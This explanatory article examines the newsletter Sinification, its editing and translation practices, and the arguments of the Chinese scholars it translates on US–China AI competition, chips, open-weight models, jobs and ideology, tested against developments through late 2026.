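# Sinification: a newsletter of translated Chinese essays and what it shows about elite views on AI

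## What Sinification is and how an issue is made

Sinification is an English-language newsletter that translates, summarises and comments on work that Chinese scholars and policy commentators write mostly for readers in China. Thomas des Garets Geddes, a China analyst, started it in October 2022 as a weekly round-up of foreign-policy commentary. It now also covers the economy, Chinese society and artificial intelligence. In *Sinification*, the newsletter's short description of itself, des Garets Geddes says the goal is to explain the world "as it is viewed by China's establishment intellectuals", in the hope of better-informed policy on China. He also pledges that the newsletter is non-partisan and independent.

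### Origins, people and money

Des Garets Geddes came to China through business. He ran an online retail company based in Europe and China from 2006 to 2012, according to *Thomas des Garets Geddes*, his profile at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), the British defence think tank where he is an associate fellow. He took a degree in Chinese Studies at SOAS in London and a master's in sociology at Oxford, where he focused on Chinese nationalism. He then worked as an analyst at the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), a think tank in Germany.

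The newsletter grew out of a Twitter feed on which des Garets Geddes posted translated commentaries. Tuvia Gering, who wrote another newsletter on Chinese debates, came across the feed and reprinted the first issue of Sinification in *October 24, 2022* (Gering and des Garets Geddes, 2022). That issue is almost all quotation, with a line or two on each speaker. Ten researchers at a Shanghai think tank react to the Biden administration's National Security Strategy, and excerpts follow on stagflation, Britain, Germany and the Communist Party's congress. The issue also covers technology, with two Chinese engineers' advice to Beijing on building a semiconductor industry that foreign governments cannot cut off. Two issues later, Sinification's *Chip War* reported a Chinese consultancy's call for "strong" measures against US controls on exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.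 Coverage of AI came later. An archive listing from Sinification shows twelve issues from July to early September 2024, on subjects such as Taiwan, EU tariffs and the coming US election, and none has AI in its title.

Sinification was short of money early on. In the last issue of 2022 (Sinification, 2022), des Garets Geddes told readers that a possible arrangement with a research institute had fallen through and that he needed a part-time assistant or volunteer translators. He was considering asking for optional contributions, as Wikipedia and the Guardian do, but did not expect them to raise much. By autumn 2025 the newsletter was an organisation that paid salaries. Its job advertisement *China Analyst / Editor* describes it as a non-profit and a charity. The post was for twelve months, with any extension dependent on funding, and the duties ranged from fact-checking to briefing journalists.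 The editors also wanted someone with experience of philanthropic funders, though the advertisement names none. Sinification's *September 2025 Digest* (2025) put the full-time salary at £35,000 to £55,000.

Some of the newsletter's money now comes from readers. Reletter's *Sinification*, an entry in a newsletter directory, lists about 240 issues as of late 2026, some free and some paid, published at a rate of two a week. Des Garets Geddes is executive director. Jacob Mardell, another former MERICS analyst, is lead analyst, and James Farquharson, who studied late-Qing history at Peking University, is research analyst. Outside specialists such as Timothy Cheek, a historian of Chinese intellectuals, also write for it. The newsletter began on Substack, a publishing platform, and still runs there. Its address was sinification.com for several years, but the late-2026 entry gives sinification.org.

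By its own count, Sinification has over 10,000 readers in 150 countries, including diplomats, policymakers, academics and journalists. That is a large readership for translated Chinese essays, though small for a newsletter. In Kalavinka Advisors' *Intellectuals, Secret Societies and China Observations*, David Ownby, a historian who also translates Chinese thinkers, said his own site had perhaps four thousand followers.

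### Whom it translates, and why anyone reads them

An establishment intellectual is a scholar or commentator who works and publishes within China's official limits, often at a state university or think tank, without speaking for the government. The AI section of the September 2025 digest shows the range: Cai Fang, an economist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences; Xu Jilin, a historian in Shanghai; and James Jianzhang Liang, chairman of the travel company Trip.com. Some authors barely fit this definition. *Killing Freedom in the Name of Freedom* translates an exchange about Harvard in which Zhao Xiao, an independent economist who once worked for the agency that supervises China's state-owned companies, remarks in passing that government overreach is the norm in China.

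Des Garets Geddes points out that China's political system is opaque, research there is restricted, and officials are hard to engage. A professor who meets officials and also publishes under their own name is therefore a useful second-best source. The evidence is indirect, because an essay shows what a well-placed person thought worth arguing and what a Chinese editor was willing to print, but not whether any official read it or agreed with it.

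### One issue taken apart

In autumn 2025 the newsletter published an essay on the contest between China and the United States over AI by Di Dongsheng, a professor of international studies at Renmin University in Beijing. Di had written it for the September 2025 edition of a Renmin periodical, the *Overseas Monthly Report*. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di argues that American firms are chasing AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks), while China is taking a more practical approach with AI Plus, its policy of applying AI across industries and public services. Di adds that Chinese developers release their models as "open source". The more precise term is open-weight, which means that anyone can download and run a model's trained parameters, though the developer may keep the training data and code private.

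A good deal of editorial material precedes Di's first paragraph, and the framing starts with the title. Di called the essay "Sino–US Strategic Competition in the Age of Artificial Intelligence". The editors headed the issue "China's AI Strategy: Encircling the Cities From the Countryside", after a comparison with Mao's civil-war strategy that Di makes once. The new title is livelier, but it makes one professor's proposals sound like state policy. In a quotation below the title, Di urges China to use subsidies, finance and diplomatic pressure to spread Chinese AI abroad. This is the essay's most combative advice, taken from the second-to-last paragraph. Di introduced it with "For example" and went on to list products from driverless cars to military systems. The quotation omits both the phrase and the list, with no ellipsis to mark the cut.

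The next part is the guest introduction, an opening comment by an outside specialist, in this case Rebecca Arcesati, who leads work on science and technology at MERICS and is a former colleague of des Garets Geddes. Arcesati summarises Di's argument and challenges it. Di expects an American AI bubble to burst; Arcesati replies that China may have a bubble of its own, in an economy built to tolerate inefficiency and falling profits, and that Xi Jinping's faith in AI is "no less messianic" than Silicon Valley's. Arcesati also suggests that Washington's shift from restricting chips to promoting American AI abroad could help its Chinese competitors.

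Ten key points follow, each a sentence or two long. They are convenient but are the least reliable part of the issue. Di writes that the decisive factors "may be data and cash flow", and elsewhere that the loss of talent to America could settle the contest. The editors drop cash flow and the "may", and write that supremacy "will hinge on" data and talent. They also leave out the passage on US chip sanctions, which Di thinks have backfired, and a claim that the Chinese have an inborn gift for mathematics. Omitting that claim spares Di some embarrassment, but it also hides something a reader might want to know when judging the author.

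The biography gives Di's year of birth (1976), posts, degrees and visiting positions in Paris, Durham, Brussels and Washington. It also credits Di with frequent exchanges with officials at the National Development and Reform Commission (China's main planning agency), the foreign and industry ministries, and the Party's International Liaison Department. These exchanges are the editors' best reason for taking the essay seriously, but the editors give no dates or topics. They list Di's research fields as international finance, American political economy and Chinese foreign policy, so on AI Di is an informed outsider with access to officials.

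The essay itself follows, in Paddy Stephens's translation. Stephens puts the original Chinese in square brackets after loaded phrases, so readers with some Chinese can check the English. In the translation, Di calls superintelligence a dose of "copium" for American technology companies, but the Chinese word is the ordinary one for a placebo [安慰剂]. The "right-wing tech bros" are, more literally, the forces of the tech right [科技右翼势力]. Both choices make Di sound more like a social-media commentator than the Chinese does. In the passage on mathematics, the English is milder than the Chinese. It refers to the talent of an "ethnicity", while the Chinese term [种族] usually means race. The English also loses a pun in Di's prediction of "distribution according to disruption" [按闹分配], which changes one character in the socialist formula "distribution according to labour" [按劳分配]. Readers of Chinese can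 see the pun in the brackets, but no note explains it to anyone else.

The editors do add notes elsewhere, giving the dates of the Fifteenth Five-Year Plan (2026–2030), explaining the Mao allusion, and pointing out that the "scaled-down" Nvidia chips are literally "castrated" ones in the original. Di also says an unnamed American strategist remarked that America will rely on Chinese Americans to defeat the Chinese. The editors looked for a public source for this, found none, and told readers so in a note. They kept the line, which is right for a translation, since Di did write it. But they added no note to Di's sweeping statement that Chinese companies "uniformly" take the open-source path.

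Other full translations have had further safeguards. For the Harvard exchange, the editors said they could not confirm who one of the two speakers was and gave their best guess. Kaiser Kuo, the podcast host who introduced it, thought "white leftists" was perhaps too gentle a translation of 白左, a Chinese term of abuse. Sinification's *China and the World* is an interview with the scholar Zhang Yunling, and another Chinese academic, Tang Shiping, reviewed the English before publication.

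### A republished interview

Some items that look like translations have a different origin. In *Sinicising AI*, Zheng Yongnian, a political scientist in Shenzhen, argues that China needs its own social science if its AI is to reflect its own values. The text is an interview by Orange Wang and Wendy Wu, published on 15 September 2025 in the *South China Morning Post*, Hong Kong's main English-language newspaper. Sinification reprinted it with permission and added an introduction by Farquharson, twelve key points and a biography.

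The reprint keeps Zheng's answers at length, along with the questions, so a reader can see which subjects the journalists raised. It has no bracketed Chinese, so readers can't check the wording as they can with Di. Di was writing for a Renmin University periodical, while Zheng was talking to a newspaper with an international readership and took care to say that building Chinese theories does not mean rejecting the West. The interview covers think tanks, Ukraine, India and the South China Sea, and AI is not its main subject. The AI label comes from the headline. Farquharson's introduction adds an opposing view that the interview lacks, from Yan Xuetong, a prominent scholar of international relations, who attributes the wish for a distinct "China school" in that field to political vanity.

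### The monthly digests

Full translations cover one author at a time. In September 2025 the editors began a monthly digest that summarizes many recent commentaries in one paragraph each. The first covered 29 commentaries, four of them about AI. Sinification's *October Digest* shows the standard format. It summarizes Liu Dian and Xu Haosen's article comparing state support for AI in China and America in four sentences, then gives the authors' job titles and the name and issue of the Chinese journal. Readers get the thesis and one example, that the American company Anthropic blocks Chinese users from its chatbot, but have to take the reasoning on trust. The summaries are also written in the author's voice, without phrases like "Liu argues", so outside the quoted phrases it is hard to tell the scholar's words from the editor's.

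Since January 2026 the digests have also gone to subscribers of Sinocism, Bill Bishop's China newsletter. Bishop announced in Sinocism's *China's Policy and Intellectual Debates* (2026) that the two newsletters would produce monthly editions together. Each edition opens with an overview that compares authors and picks out unusual positions, then lists every item in one line before giving the paragraphs. The February edition, Sinocism's *Chinese Debates on a Fragmenting Global Order* (2026), covered four weeks of articles and added late commentary on Iran after the strikes that killed its Supreme Leader.

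A one-paragraph summary can lose part of an author's argument, as a reader's comment under the January issue showed. The editors had summarised Meng Weizhan, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, as calling Trumpism "a product of liberal values pushed to their extreme". The comment, at Sinocism (2026), supplied the full Chinese passage. Meng argued that Trumpism is a reaction against liberal values taken too far, but added that those values have their merits and that many countries once accepted them. The summary blurred the first point and left out the second. It did keep the Chinese idiom [物极必反], which means that things pushed to an extreme turn into their opposite, and this gave readers of Chinese a clue to Meng's meaning.

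By July 2026 the editors were drafting the summaries with the help of AI. According to their note in Sinocism's *Advantage Does Not Equal Victory* (2026), people choose the articles, decide which points to bring out and in what order, and revise the drafts. At least one error got through revision in the same issue, where the economist Liu Shijin appears to recommend using "50 per cent of macroeconomic" to address a problem, with a noun missing after "macroeconomic". Mardell writes in the overview that much of that month's Chinese commentary on AI was "boilerplate" and that the editors passed over it for two pieces more sceptical of China's progress, a choice that affects how representative the digest can be.

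At the end of the October 2025 digest, Sinification asks readers to keep in mind that its authors range "from conservative hawks and state propagandists to moderate and liberal thinkers". The individual entries give readers little help in placing an author within that range. In the January 2026 overview, for example, the editors call Zhang Weiwei "tub-thumping" and Xu Jilin a liberal, but the entries describe Zhang as the director of an institute at Fudan and Xu as a professor of history.

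## How the translated authors think China can compete in AI

Di Dongsheng and Liu Shaoshan wrote Sinification's two most detailed plans for competing in AI, both in 2025. Di, the Renmin University professor, writes about great-power politics, while Liu heads a robotics centre in Shenzhen and runs a robotics company. Both concluded that the outcome will depend on whose AI the rest of the world adopts.

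### Di's route around America

Di puts the United States slightly ahead of China, with everyone else far behind. The September 2025 essay likens the American pursuit of AGI to a Daoist's search for immortality. Di says Americans expect general-purpose language models to reach a sudden moment of enlightenment, and hope to beat China by getting there first. Under AI Plus, Chinese companies improve existing work in mines, ports, hospitals and hotels, and rely on revenue from customers. Di's evidence is a visit to one unlisted company, MegaRobo Technologies, which automates laboratory work for drug and semiconductor firms. Di calls its sales "remarkably high" but gives no figure.

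Some Chinese firms, such as DeepSeek, do build general-purpose models, and they give them away. Di thinks this stops American companies from becoming monopolies and draws other countries' developers to China's side, much as Mao's forces built up strength in the countryside before they took the cities. Bill Bishop had already applied this comparison to Chinese open-source AI in May 2025, according to Personal Learnings' *Sinocism*, an outside guide to his newsletter of the same name.

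Di expects the American bet to fail. Di compares 2025 with 1999, when Di was a graduate student trying to interest investors in a company that would sell "effective clicks" to websites. Nvidia, which makes the chips, earns real money, but Di sees little prospect of profit for most other well-known AI firms. Nvidia and its big customers also support one another through a loop of debt, valuations and orders. Di thinks AI may keep approaching superintelligence without ever reaching it, and that the bubble will burst once investors accept this. The essay puts both the peak of the mania and the crash between 2026 and 2030. It advises investors to start selling at once, hold gold, silver and renminbi, and buy the surviving companies later.

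Di thinks data and cash flow may be decisive because more than six billion people live outside China and the United States, and the country that gets data and revenue from them will improve its AI faster. Di therefore advises China to push its AI abroad, at a loss if necessary, and to drive down the price of AI as its factories did with manufactured goods.

Free models may not produce the data and revenue that Di's conclusion depends on. A company that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own servers sends the developer neither. To collect them, China has to sell something else, such as hosted access to the models, or the cars, household robots and diagnostic systems that Di lists. The essay does not explain how giving away models would lead to those sales, or consider that governments might refuse to let their citizens' data leave the country. The advice to sell at a loss also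 fits badly with Di's earlier praise of Chinese firms for relying on paying customers.

### Keeping the factories

In *China's AI Moment*, a speech that the website Guancha published in April 2025, Di argues separately that AI could help China keep its manufacturing. Factories are usually expected to leave a country as its wages rise. Di says this has traditionally happened once labour costs reach five to ten times those of the next location.

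The speech traces the centre of world industry over six centuries, from China to southern Europe, the Netherlands, Britain, America and Japan, and after 1992 back to the Chinese coast. Di attributes China's early loss of industry to the Ming dynasty's decision to give up ocean voyages, so on this account both sea power and wages could move industry. Costs in China are now rising again because the government wants higher living standards and a cleaner environment. Some production has moved to Vietnam and India since 2012, mostly from the supply chains of foreign companies such as Apple.

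Di thinks automation could stop manufacturing from moving to countries with cheaper labour, because labour would be only a small part of the cost. Di points to "dark factories" in Jiangsu, Zhejiang, Shenzhen and Dongguan that run day and night while a few technicians monitor them from a control room. Di calls the struggle for manufacturing zero-sum and hopes that India's ambitions fail. James Farquharson, who translated the speech, found this bluntness refreshing compared with the pious tone of much Chinese writing on foreign policy.

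But robots make wages matter less everywhere, including in America and India. Electricity, nearby suppliers, tariffs and distance to customers would then matter more. China is strong on electricity and suppliers but exposed to tariffs, and Di does not analyse any of this. The speech is also hard to reconcile with the September essay, which proposes selling Chinese AI to developing countries, because countries that never industrialise will have less to spend on it. In the Bloomberg column *If China AI Is So Great, Why Aren’t Its Tech Stocks?*, Ren (2026) reported a sharp rise in AI adoption by Chinese manufacturers. That fits Di's mechanism, though adoption alone does not show that factories are staying in China.

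### Liu's plan: copy the internet

*Going Global*, Liu's essay from June 2025, treats the spread of AI as an engineering and standards problem. Liu's model is TCP/IP, the rules by which computers exchange data over the internet. The US government paid for its development, and in March 1982 the Defense Department made it the standard for military communications. On 1 January 1983 the whole network switched over, and any machine that did not support TCP/IP lost its connection. The government also paid contractors and universities to write versions for the main types of computer, and Berkeley included the code in its public release of the Unix operating system. Other institutions could then adopt the protocol without building it themselves.

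Liu combines this history with Everett Rogers's *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962), which sorts people into five groups by how readily they adopt something new. Liu assigns each of four levers to one or two of these groups.

| Lever | Whom it should win over | American precedent | China in mid-2025, according to Liu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Innovators, who want the most advanced technology | ARPANET, the military research network that preceded the internet | DeepSeek-R1 performs about as well as OpenAI's o1 in maths and coding |
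| Open source | Early adopters, who also want something usable | Free TCP/IP code in Berkeley Unix | More than ten very large open models, with far less reach than American ones |
| Standards | The early majority, who wait for an industry standard | The compulsory switch of 1983 | Little control over the main international committee |
| Talent | The late majority and laggards | American engineers who ran the internet's standards bodies | Many leading researchers, but no system for sending them abroad |

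The last match is the loosest. Engineers on a standards committee persuade other engineers, who are hardly the last people to adopt a technology.

Liu acknowledges that China is weak in open models, robot software and international standard-setting. Meta's LLaMA 2 models had more downloads and citations on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, than all Chinese open models combined, though the editors note that Liu gives no period for this comparison. Chinese alternatives to ROS, the American-led software framework for robots, had few foreign contributors and incomplete documentation. An American agency holds the secretariat of SC 42, the main international committee for AI standards, and Chinese experts lead only one of its five working groups, the one on computational methods. Convenors from Canada, the United States, Ireland and Japan lead the others.

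Liu thinks Chinese developers should bypass the standards committees by building their preferred specifications into open-source code and into robots for emerging markets, so that anyone who adopts the product also adopts the standard. Liu also wants a Chinese equivalent of Hugging Face and a state fund to help universities and companies take part in standards bodies. Liu recommends AIRSHIP, a project of Liu's own institute, as one platform for spreading Chinese standards, and the editors point out Liu's involvement.

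The TCP/IP analogy is weak for the models themselves. Two computers must share a protocol to communicate, so every new user makes it more valuable to the others, and anyone who leaves is cut off. But two companies can exchange documents even if they use different language models, and a developer can often change models by redirecting requests to another provider and repeating some tests. Observatory Agent Phenomenology's *China AI Watcher* (2026), an automated news digest, reported in March 2026 that the American coding tool Cursor had built on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Liu wants this kind of foreign adoption, but it gives China little lasting influence, since Cursor could build its next version on another model. Beijing also has no equivalent of the 1983 deadline, because it cannot disconnect foreign users who switch.

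The analogy works better for the robots and software used with the models than for the models themselves. A hospital or port that has bought Chinese robots, trained its staff on them and written software for them will find it expensive to switch to another supplier. Liu writes at length about robots and their software, so the plan is more substantial than the comparison with DeepSeek suggests. But its open-source part is easy to copy. In a guest introduction, Jordan Schneider of the newsletter ChinaTalk directs American readers to a proposal to build an American DeepSeek.

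### Whether the experts should leave

The two authors seem to want opposite things on talent. Di fears that American salaries will draw away China's best mathematicians and AI researchers. Di expects that for some time America will have fewer but better people, while China will have more in reserve.

Liu, who worked for Microsoft and LinkedIn and later benefited from a Chinese programme to attract experts from overseas, thinks that bringing people home is not enough. Liu cites a 2023 report by the think tank MacroPolo, which found that 38 per cent of top AI researchers in the United States came originally from China and 37 per cent from America. Liu presents this as a sign of China's standing, though Di would see it as a loss. Liu wants the state to help more experts take university posts and start laboratories and companies in countries in the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure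 programme.

The two views could be reconciled, since Di worries about California and Liu has in mind places like Central Asia or Africa. But a researcher tempted by an American salary is unlikely to choose a poorer country without a large subsidy, and Liu suggests funds for this but no amounts. American politics may also ease Di's worry. In Yicai Global's *Impact of Jensen Huang Incident on US Tech Talent Policy* (2026), the commentator Hou Guanhua argues that the Chinese ancestry of Nvidia's chief executive helped turn a private affair into a matter of national security. If Chinese-born researchers draw the same conclusion, fewer may want to go to the United States.

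### Planning and a common chip language

Two short entries in the October 2025 digest discuss what the state should organise at home. Liu Dian and Xu Haosen, as Sinification summarises them, describe American policy as market competition that the government backs through deregulation, support for huge projects, and limits on rivals' access to chips and models. They say China instead relies on planning, common standards and open models offered as "public goods". They think China should use its manufacturing depth to get ahead in robots, where American control of key supplies would matter less. This is close to what Di and Liu Shaoshan argue, though it assumes the robots will not need advanced American chips.

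Tang Zhimin, a dean at the Shenzhen University of Advanced Technology, wants Chinese chipmakers to build all their general processors and AI chips on RISC-V, an open instruction set that no single company controls. An instruction set is the list of basic commands that software can give a processor. Chinese chipmakers use several incompatible ones, so engineers repeat one another's work. The comparison with TCP/IP does hold here, because software written for one instruction set will not run directly on another, and each new user of an instruction set gives programmers more reason to support it. Sharing one would not help China make smaller transistors, but Tang argues that transistor speeds are levelling off and that gains now come from combining many processor cores.

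### The forecasts in late 2026

Di's doubt about superintelligence is difficult to test, because progress that will stop short of it looks like ordinary progress until it levels off, and it had not levelled off by late 2026. Di's remark that some firms work less efficiently when they use AI to write code is now outdated. The leading American models often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and Chinese companies are pursuing the same ability. China AI Dispatch's *The Price War Is Over* reports that the Beijing company Zhipu says its GLM-5.1 model worked unaided for eight hours on a complex engineering task, taking more than 1,200 steps. Di's division between American dreamers and Chinese craftsmen was already too simple in 2025, as Di partly admits in the passage on DeepSeek, and it describes Zhipu poorly.

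Di was right that China would stay close. According to Stanford's AI Index, which the same newsletter cites, the best American model's lead on Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, shrank from over 300 points in May 2023 to 39 in March 2026. ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026), a selection of Chinese technology news from that summer, reports that GLM-5.2 leads certain global benchmarks and DeepSeek V4 matches OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on many tasks. The gap may since have widened. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a commentator's newsletter, put the American lead at nine months in late November, up from between three and six. That is one person's estimate, but it followed new American restrictions, which are a reason to expect a wider gap.

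The price revolution has been uneven. In August 2025, a month before Di's essay, a Chinese article listed in ETO's *NVIDIA's H20s under scrutiny* (2025) took a price rise at DeepSeek as a sign that China's AI price war was ending. Zhipu later raised its prices by 10 per cent and charged nearly as much for its coding service as Anthropic does for Claude Sonnet. Chinese models could still undercut American ones in mid-2026, as ETO's headline indicates. But a developer that can charge more has little reason to sell at a loss unless the state pays.

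The bubble has not burst. Nvidia's quarterly revenue reached $81.62 billion in May 2026, up 85 per cent in a year, according to a CNBC story carried by Ubirata Online. Di exempted Nvidia from the criticism and expected the bubble to grow before it burst, so this does not refute Di's argument, but it does count against the advice to start selling in 2025. China also has some speculation. ETO's *Big wins for Qwen and open-source* (2026) lists a report that start-ups were falsely relabelling talking appliances and other products as "AI+" to attract investors, although Di had written that Chinese firms do not depend on telling stories to the markets.

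Yao Yang, an economist at the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics, agrees that AI is a bubble but expects it to end differently. Sinocism's *Trump's Tiger-Riding Predicament* (2026), the digest for March, summarises Yao's comments in the *Economic Observer* of 26 March. Yao thinks that Silicon Valley has deliberately inflated the bubble, and that a Chinese breakthrough in photonic chips, which compute with light, could burst it within two to five years. The summary does not explain how, but presumably a much cheaper or faster chip would sharply reduce the value of the data centres that American companies have filled with Nvidia chips. Yao's main point is that reviving spending at home is more urgent for Beijing than AI. Yao differs in this from Di, who would spend state money on customers abroad.

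Di wrote in September 2025 that American chip sanctions had created a Chinese supply chain, that the two sides had reached a stalemate, and that China would probably counter-attack within five years. Much of what followed supports the first claim. In May 2026, eWeek's *Jensen Huang* (2026) reported that Nvidia's chief executive had "largely conceded" the Chinese market to Huawei and blamed American controls. China AI Dispatch reported that Washington cleared sales of the powerful H200 chip to about ten Chinese companies that month, and that Beijing banned a weaker Nvidia chip, designed to comply with the controls, a day later. Zhipu trained GLM-5.1 entirely on Huawei hardware. Mueller, in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*, makes Di's argument from the American side. But Mueller also mentions a $47 billion Chinese chip fund and Beijing's pressure on companies not to buy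 from Nvidia, so the sanctions alone don't explain the growth of China's chip industry.

A scandal produced evidence that China still wanted American chips. In late October 2026 the *New York Times* reported suspicions that an executive at a Singapore data-centre company was a Chinese spy, had a close relationship with Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and had helped China obtain restricted chips. Huang admitted to an affair, denied knowing of any link to Chinese intelligence, and lost his job for eleven days. China's foreign ministry called the reports smears. By December, ChinaTechNews' *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) put the value of restricted Nvidia chips in China at $10 billion. If that figure is roughly right, Chinese buyers were far from self-sufficient.

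*Is investigation into Jensen Huang about counter-espionage* (2026), a commentary in the state-run newspaper Global Times, asks whether the affair was a political witch hunt. In mid-November, des Garets Geddes's newsletter ran a piece by the commentator Huang Ping, who ignored the spying question, under the title "Why the Jensen Huang Scandal Is China's Opportunity". *The Biggest Casualty of the Nvidia Scandal Is China* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute in Washington, takes the opposite view and asks whether Jensen Huang's support for China's AI ambitions will survive the return to Nvidia.

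In the short run the American view looks stronger. The US Commerce Department responded with controls on remote access, the use of American chips in data centres outside China. *The Gulf Is America's Next AI Security Test* (Dent, 2026) calls them the most serious effort yet to close the loopholes, though significant ones remain. Parekh adds that Washington and the American AI companies acted that month against smuggling and against distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's answers.

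In the longer term, the outcome depends on how fast Huawei and other Chinese suppliers can grow. A Chinese commentary from 28 November, which Cowhig (2026) published in a ChatGPT translation, argues that the relative gap in chips is narrowing while the absolute gap widens. For example, if China went from 10 units of computing power to 30 while America went from 100 to 200, China's total would rise from 10 to 15 per cent of America's, but the absolute gap would grow from 90 units to 170. Di's counter-attack depends on the absolute gap starting to shrink by about 2030.

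## The risks the authors see in jobs, values and political control

Di Dongsheng's plan for winning foreign markets comes from an essay that is much gloomier about AI's effects on society. Before turning to the contest with America, Di forecasts mass unemployment and a struggle over who gets government money.

### Jobs, wages and births

Di argues that earlier machines destroyed occupations but created larger ones. Cars put coachmen out of work, but there were soon far more drivers than there had ever been coachmen, as well as mechanics and road workers. Di expects few new jobs this time, because robots will also build and repair the robots. Di saw a small example in the café at MegaRobo, the laboratory-automation company, where two robotic arms can make a thousand drinks a day and the human "manager" only restocks supplies.

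Di thinks AI will hurt graduates of every subject. American AI, which writes, paints and codes, mainly replaces people with arts degrees (Di counts programming as a kind of writing). Chinese AI does more to replace scientists and engineers, so Di dismisses the common advice to study engineering and avoid the humanities. Di expects knowledge to lose much of its market value and the worldwide boom in higher education to collapse. A job will become a privilege, and most people will contribute by consuming things and giving one another "emotional value".

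Di calls part of this forecast a hunch, and the essay contains a counter-example. It praises MegaRobo's automated laboratories for freeing researchers with doctorates to do more valuable work, so in that case the machines help skilled people rather than replace them. But the forecast does not depend on superintelligence, which Di doubts will ever arrive. It only requires machines to do ordinary work well enough and more cheaply than people.

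The political part of the forecast is more original. Marxists expected that once goods were abundant, society would share them out according to need. Di thinks this underestimates the darker side of human nature, and predicts "distribution according to disruption", in which the groups that most alarm the ruling class get the most subsidies and privileges. Di does not explain why, but the reason is presumably bargaining power, since people whose labour nobody needs cannot gain anything by striking and can only cause trouble. Di does not exempt China, and proposes judging whether any country is truly socialist by how wide the gap becomes between the lives of those who control AI and those it controls. But governments can also respond to disruption with police, and Di does not consider when rulers would choose subsidies instead.

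*American Decline, Chinese Exposure*, Sinification's June 2026 digest, summarises a better argument for expecting few replacement jobs. Jiang Xiaojuan, who chairs a national advisory committee on data, says AI is reducing the same kinds of work in every industry at once. A bookkeeper who loses a job at a steel company cannot move to a retailer that has automated its bookkeeping too. Jiang also objects that companies get tax rebates for buying equipment but nothing comparable for hiring people.

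So far, the Chinese evidence looks more like a hiring freeze than the collapse Di expects. In Caixin's *AI Is Freezing Entry-Level Hiring More Than Cutting Jobs* (2026), Zhang Dandan, an economist at Peking University, says employers are holding back on new junior posts rather than laying off staff en masse. Caixin's *AI Drives a Two-Way Shift in China’s Labor Market, Survey Shows* (2026) reports that demand for AI-related workers on the recruitment platform Zhaopin has surged since late 2022, while openings in editing and customer service have shrunk. AI is creating some jobs, but these figures do not show whether people who lost their old jobs are getting the new ones. There are layoffs too. *Workers in China worry over being replaced* (Chan and Fu, 2026) describes a Beijing programmer whose boss asked whether AI could soon take over coding. Two weeks later, the company laid off the programmer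 and about 160 colleagues.

The labour economist Cai Fang has the most developed proposals. In Sinification's September 2025 digest, Cai says the government should side with workers and stop posing as a neutral arbitrator. Cai would require employers to show how their recruitment algorithms work and to leave final decisions on hiring and firing to a person. Cai also wants compulsory retraining and social security for gig workers.

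Cai explained the theory behind this in a book introduction, which the newsletter The East is Read published in English as *Cai Fang* (2026). Cai divides automation into two phases. In the first, AI removes jobs that need little skill and creates jobs that need more, so education helps people keep up, although inequality grows. In the second, AI matches or surpasses human intelligence and tends to replace all jobs, so differences in skill no longer matter. Cai already sees the first phase everywhere and early signs of the second. Di's forecast is similar but skips the first phase.

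The two phases explain why Cai wants to stop aiming benefits at particular groups. If nobody knows which degree or skill will protect a worker, officials cannot know in advance who will need help. In June 2026 Cai made specific proposals on the front page of *Study Times*, the newspaper of the Central Party School, which trains senior officials. In the translation, Pekingnology's *Cai Fang's prescription for AI job disruption in China* (2026), Cai recommends moving from minimum wages towards living wages, drawing on the idea of a universal basic income to widen the minimum living allowance, and giving all older people a basic pension whether or not they have contributed. Cai also argues that a company profits at once when it replaces workers, while the benefits of creating jobs come later and go to society as a whole, so the state should pay companies some of those benefits in advance.

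Some of this already appears in official policy. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, notes that the State Council's AI Plus plan of August 2025 called for assessing the risk to employment and steering innovation towards work that creates jobs. Unconditional pensions would go much further, and Cai's article gives no estimate of their cost.

Huang Yiping, dean of Peking University's National School of Development, gives an economic reason for putting more money in people's hands. He sees falling prices as a danger, whereas Di treats them as a step towards the abundance Marx predicted. In Sinification's May digest, *Strategic Stability, Structural Strain* (2026), Huang describes a "substitution spiral". Each company saves money by replacing workers, so wages fall and households buy less, which pushes companies to cut costs again by replacing more workers. Cheap credit may not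 help, because in China it has tended to raise production more than spending, so prices rise briefly and then come under stronger downward pressure.

The spiral is not inevitable. People who keep their wages gain from falling prices, and the owners of AI companies may spend or invest their profits. But if the gains go mainly to people who save them, total spending falls unless the state moves some of the money to people who will spend it. As a rough guide to the sums involved, the economist Liu Shijin wants, in the same digest, to raise the pensions of 170 to 180 million rural people from about 249 yuan a month to between 600 and 1,000. That would cost roughly 0.7 to 1.6 trillion yuan a year.

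In the September 2025 digest, Trip.com chairman James Liang argues that AI is leading young people to put off marriage and children. Liang says AI is removing junior tasks such as checking legal documents and correcting code, so graduates spend longer on low pay while preparing for work, just when they might start families. Liang wants more years of free education, help for young people preparing for careers, and large subsidies for parents. In October, according to Sinification, Liang and Huang Wenzheng proposed a population fund worth 2 to 5 per cent of GDP, financed by long-term bonds.

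Liang's diagnosis fits the figures on junior hiring, but the remedy is harder to defend. A child born in 2027 would look for a first job in the late 2040s, when there may be few available if Di or Cai is right. Liang replies, in effect, that a large population supplies talent, customers, and data for improving algorithms. But Chinese companies could also find customers and data abroad, as Di recommends.

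### Whether Chinese AI will spread Chinese values

In the April 2025 speech, Di turns from factories to ideology. He cites a friend who used to run the China division of Midjourney, an image-generation company, and who said that language models rest on values and image models on aesthetics. Di's argument is that a chatbot that answers questions about good and evil influences what its users think is good. An image model given the word "beautiful" has to produce a particular nose and pair of eyes, and over time such images shape people's taste. Di adds that video models bring control of narrative and discourse power [话语权], the ability to set the terms, standards and values that others adopt. Di concludes that whoever leads in all three will dominate the ideology of the century, and that control of AI is a matter of survival for the Party and the nation.

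Di sees three ideologies in competition: the declining liberalism of America's Democrats, the "Dark Enlightenment" of its tech right, and China's "centre-left accelerationism", which promises rapid technological development for the benefit of the people. Di thinks China can win, and cites an entrepreneur who exports Chinese short dramas, including a popular genre titled "Billionaire CEO Falls in Love with Me, Post-Menopause!" The entrepreneur uses AI to find the plots that most appeal to women in their forties, then hires European and American writers to move the action from Shenzhen to Los Angeles or Paris. The writers can also turn the fox spirits of Chinese legend into vampires and werewolves.

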